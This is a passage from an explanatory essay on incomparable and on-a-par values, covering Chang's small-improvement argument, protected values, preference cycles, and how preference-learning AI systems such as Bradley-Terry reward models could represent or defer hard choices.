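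The argument therefore does not show which principle to give up. But if the commuter makes the first three judgements, no set of scores can reproduce them, because scores satisfy both principles.

### Ignorance or vagueness?

One reply is that the commuter simply doesn't know which career is better. If one might be far better than the other, an extra $1,000 would not tell her which. On this view, she should conclude that she doesn't know, rather than that neither is better.

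Chang answers with an example in which ignorance seems impossible. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant jasmine tea would taste better to her than the first, but still not better than the coffee. She knows everything relevant, because the question is only how the drinks taste to her. When someone objected that her memory of the coffee might fade before she tries the tea, Chang suggested using two dresses that the person can see side by side.

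A critic could accept this for tastes and still insist that nobody knows enough about careers. Chang also describes a committee that studies the work of two philosophers thoroughly and concludes that neither has shown more talent. According to Chang, the committee has positive evidence for this, and anyone who thinks it is wrong must explain why careful people make this mistake so often. This example is less convincing than the tea example, because even a careful committee could overlook a difference larger than the small improvement.

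The other main reply is that "better" is vague. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, claims that the argument does not distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness. If it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better, the first premise is not true either. Vagueness would also explain why an extra $1,000 does not settle which career is better, just as the loss of one hair does not settle which man is balder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, supporters of this view add that everyone already accepts vagueness, so we need not posit a more mysterious relation.

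In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang replies that vague cases and hard choices call for different responses. When a word is vague, people may settle the question by arbitrarily making it more precise or by flipping a coin. Chang thinks the relation between the options in a hard choice never makes it permissible to flip a coin.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, disagrees. A traveller may be unable to rank a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, against one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Tossing a coin seems a good way to settle that choice, but it seems wrong for Sartre's student. Whether a coin toss is appropriate may therefore depend on how much is at stake. If it does, our reactions to coin tosses are poor evidence that parity differs from vagueness.

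### What a learner infers from such answers

Suppose the assistant asks the commuter about each pair of careers many times. She picks the better-paid legal career over the ordinary one 98% of the time, but splits her answers evenly between philosophy and each legal career. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, with β = 1, place philosophy midway between the two legal careers, 0.72 from each, although her answers don't rank it above or below either. The model then predicts that she will choose the better-paid legal career over philosophy 67% of the time, and philosophy over the ordinary legal career 67% of the time.

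If she were indifferent between philosophy and the ordinary legal career, she would pick the better-paid legal career over philosophy 98% of the time too. Adding a slightly improved option can therefore rule out indifference, but not ignorance. If she is unsure how much she would enjoy the law, any misjudgement affects both legal careers equally, so she could waver between philosophy and either legal career while reliably preferring the better-paid legal career to the ordinary one.

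Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes the eight-point scale that raters used for early Claude models. The scale had no midpoint, so raters had to favour one answer. Almost all developers reduce such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards how strongly the rater preferred one answer.

Abstentions alone would not reveal incomparability. Wang considers adding an "incommensurable" answer (meaning that neither option is better and the two are not equal) but doubts that most people could reliably distinguish it from uncertainty or indifference. Experts might be able to, but they would not represent the public. The small-improvement test avoids part of this difficulty, because the commuter can answer its questions without knowing these terms.

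### Values people refuse to trade

Some people refuse to make certain comparisons. Psychologists call a value protected if someone says that no amount of money or other benefit would justify giving it up. Common examples include human lives and endangered species.

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagines someone offering a person a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. He does not conclude that companionship is worth more, since anyone who took the money would then be acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's view makes incomparability depend on social conventions such as marriage.

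A learner could instead represent a person's refusal to trade away a value by giving that value infinite weight. But someone who gave a value infinite weight would have to accept any other loss to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of harming it, and hardly anyone behaves this way.

Experiments also suggest that some refusals are less absolute than they sound. In 2000, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people who had called a value protected would often accept a trade-off if the harm was small or unlikely and the benefit large. Asking them to think of counterexamples also weakened their refusals.

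How someone describes the trade matters too. In another study published that year, Philip Tetlock and colleagues told participants about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a child's transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. Participants had a lower opinion of an administrator who chose the child after long thought than of one who chose the child immediately. When the choice was between two children, long thought improved their opinion. They seem to have objected to weighing a life against money, even though money spent elsewhere in a hospital can also save lives.

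In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported on surveys that asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals. Among people who regarded the disputed issues as sacred, adding material benefits to a deal increased opposition, while a symbolic concession from the other side reduced it.

When a person refuses a trade but accepts after the question is changed, the refusal may have been an exaggeration, or the new question may describe a different trade. An assistant that is told "never" should therefore ask about specific cases before recording either what the person would accept in exchange or that they would always refuse. If it just keeps raising the offer, it may learn only that the person is offended.

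### Cycles

A person can also rank every pair of options and still produce no overall order. Suppose three options score as follows on three values:

| Option | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If someone always picks the option that wins on more values, she picks B over A, A over C and C over B. Her preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. If she would pay a dollar for each swap, she could trade A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up where she started with three dollars less.

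Each option wins one comparison and loses one, so a Bradley–Terry fit, which depends only on total wins, gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. It would give the same scores for someone who is indifferent and answers at random. The first person gives the same answer to a given pair every time, while the second changes hers half the time. The loss is the same for both, so it does not show which kind of person produced the answers.

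In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce cycles in the laboratory. Students chose between two gambles at a time from a series of five, which ran from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each step along the series lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24. Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, which made a difference of 1 in 24 hard to see. Many participants tended to choose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours in the series, but the better chance when the gambles were at opposite ends and the difference in chances was obvious.

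These results are weak evidence of how common cycles are, because Tversky selected 8 of 18 students for the main experiment after a preliminary session had shown that they were likely to produce cycles. Later researchers questioned whether even these students had cyclic preferences. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the results were consistent with transitive preferences that vary from one occasion to the next.

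Suppose someone judges the three options above by only one value each day, and uses each value on a third of the days. Her rankings are then A, C, B on some days, B, A, C on others and C, B, A on the rest. Each ranking is consistent, but over many days she picks B over A two-thirds of the time, and likewise A over C and C over B, which looks like a cycle.

Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in the cycle. If someone's rankings vary, the percentages of times they make each choice still can't total more than 200. The person who counts winning values makes all three choices every time, for a total of 300, so varying rankings can't explain the cycle. To find a true cycle, a researcher has to repeat each question often enough to measure these percentages, and most datasets don't include enough repeats.

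### What the commuter's own choice would show

If the commuter becomes a philosopher, an observer who relies on revealed preference will conclude that she ranked philosophy at least as high as law. But the observer would see the same choice in each of three cases that Wang lists: she preferred philosophy all along, she found the careers impossible to rank and picked one, or she came to prefer philosophy while deliberating.

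She might show other signs, such as putting off the decision for months or showing no interest when a law firm raises its offer by $1,000. But people also delay when they lack information, and they ignore small increases when changing their plans would be a nuisance.

Most people choose a career only a few times, so an observer cannot estimate how often a person would pick each one. Later behaviour may also mislead. Someone who chose philosophy might turn down a legal job at twice the salary ten years later because she has come to care about the questions she works on. An assistant that treats her refusal as evidence of what she wanted at the start would mistake a result of her choice for its cause.

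Asking has one advantage here, because the assistant can present a slightly improved legal career at any time, whereas an observer has to wait for someone to offer her one.

### Acting without a complete order

One response is to give the system a preference order that leaves some pairs of options unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing an option's value by several numbers or by a range. Suppose the commuter's values allow any weight from 0.4 to 0.8 on each extra minute of travel, and the park is worth 3.1. If the park route takes three minutes longer, the delay subtracts at most 2.4, so the park route is better at every permitted weight. At eight minutes the delay subtracts at least 3.2, so the main road is always better. At six minutes it subtracts between 2.4 and 4.8, so which route is better depends on the weight, and the two are left unranked. They remain unranked if the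 delay is cut to five and a half minutes, as the small-improvement argument requires.

Wang proposes, but has not tested, a similar design in which a system contains several reward models with slightly different weights and treats a choice as hard when the models disagree. The simpler method of listing every option that no other option beats on all counts would not be enough. It would list eating a piece of cake alongside preventing a genocide, because eating cake scores higher on taste.

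The range is difficult to find from data because an apparent range could mean either that the commuter has an exact price the assistant has not yet learned, or that her values leave the price open. More questions would narrow the range only in the first case. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges cannot represent parity, so this design may fit incomparability or vagueness better.

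Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and hand them to people. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project, led by Chang, to build simplified versions of such machines. A recruitment system, for example, would flag two candidates who are on a par. The hiring committee would then decide which values matter most in this case, and its decision would shape the system's later rankings.

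In an interview with Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), Chang says that people can resolve such choices by committing to one option, and that the commitment gives them a new reason for it. If this is right, the commuter's answer creates a preference instead of revealing one. The assistant should respect it from then on, but should not treat it as evidence of what she valued before. The way the assistant asks is also a risk, because people may commit to whatever it presents as their own view. Participants in Wu's experiment readily defended answers they had not given.

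Wang criticises the proposal for not specifying which kinds of AI it covers. Language models can already describe a choice as hard, although Wang doubts that this amounts to facing one. People have long relied on ordinary software that does not recognise hard choices. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and dangerous.

A system can act without ranking every option, even though the need to act is the best defence of systems that do. It can follow Amartya Sen's rule of taking any option as long as no other is better. A known weakness of this rule is that it lets someone who chose music over law later swap her musical career for a legal one slightly worse than the one she turned down, and then swap that for a musical career slightly worse than her first. She could not rank the careers at either swap, yet she ends up worse off than she began. The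 philosopher John Broome replies that choosing music over law also means choosing it over any worse legal career, so she should decline the first swap unless she repudiates her earlier choice. A system could follow the same policy by keeping a record of the options it has turned down.

Chance creates a harder problem. Suppose a coin flip will decide her career. Under the first plan, heads means law and tails means music, each with a small bonus. Under the second, heads means music and tails means law, with no bonus. The first plan seems better because it offers the same chances of the same careers, plus a bonus. Yet however the coin lands, her career under the first plan, even with the bonus, is no better than her career under the second. The philosopher Caspar Hare argues for taking the bonus, but philosophers still disagree.

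People can sometimes make the hard choice in advance and leave the quick decisions to a system. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues on allocating donated livers in the United States. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients fairer access but adds transport time and risk. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules, ruled out those that another rule beat on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. The rule they adopt will then rank patients automatically each time a liver becomes available. That ranking implies an exact rate of exchange between deaths and fairness, but the policymakers may have had no such rate in mind when choosing the rule.
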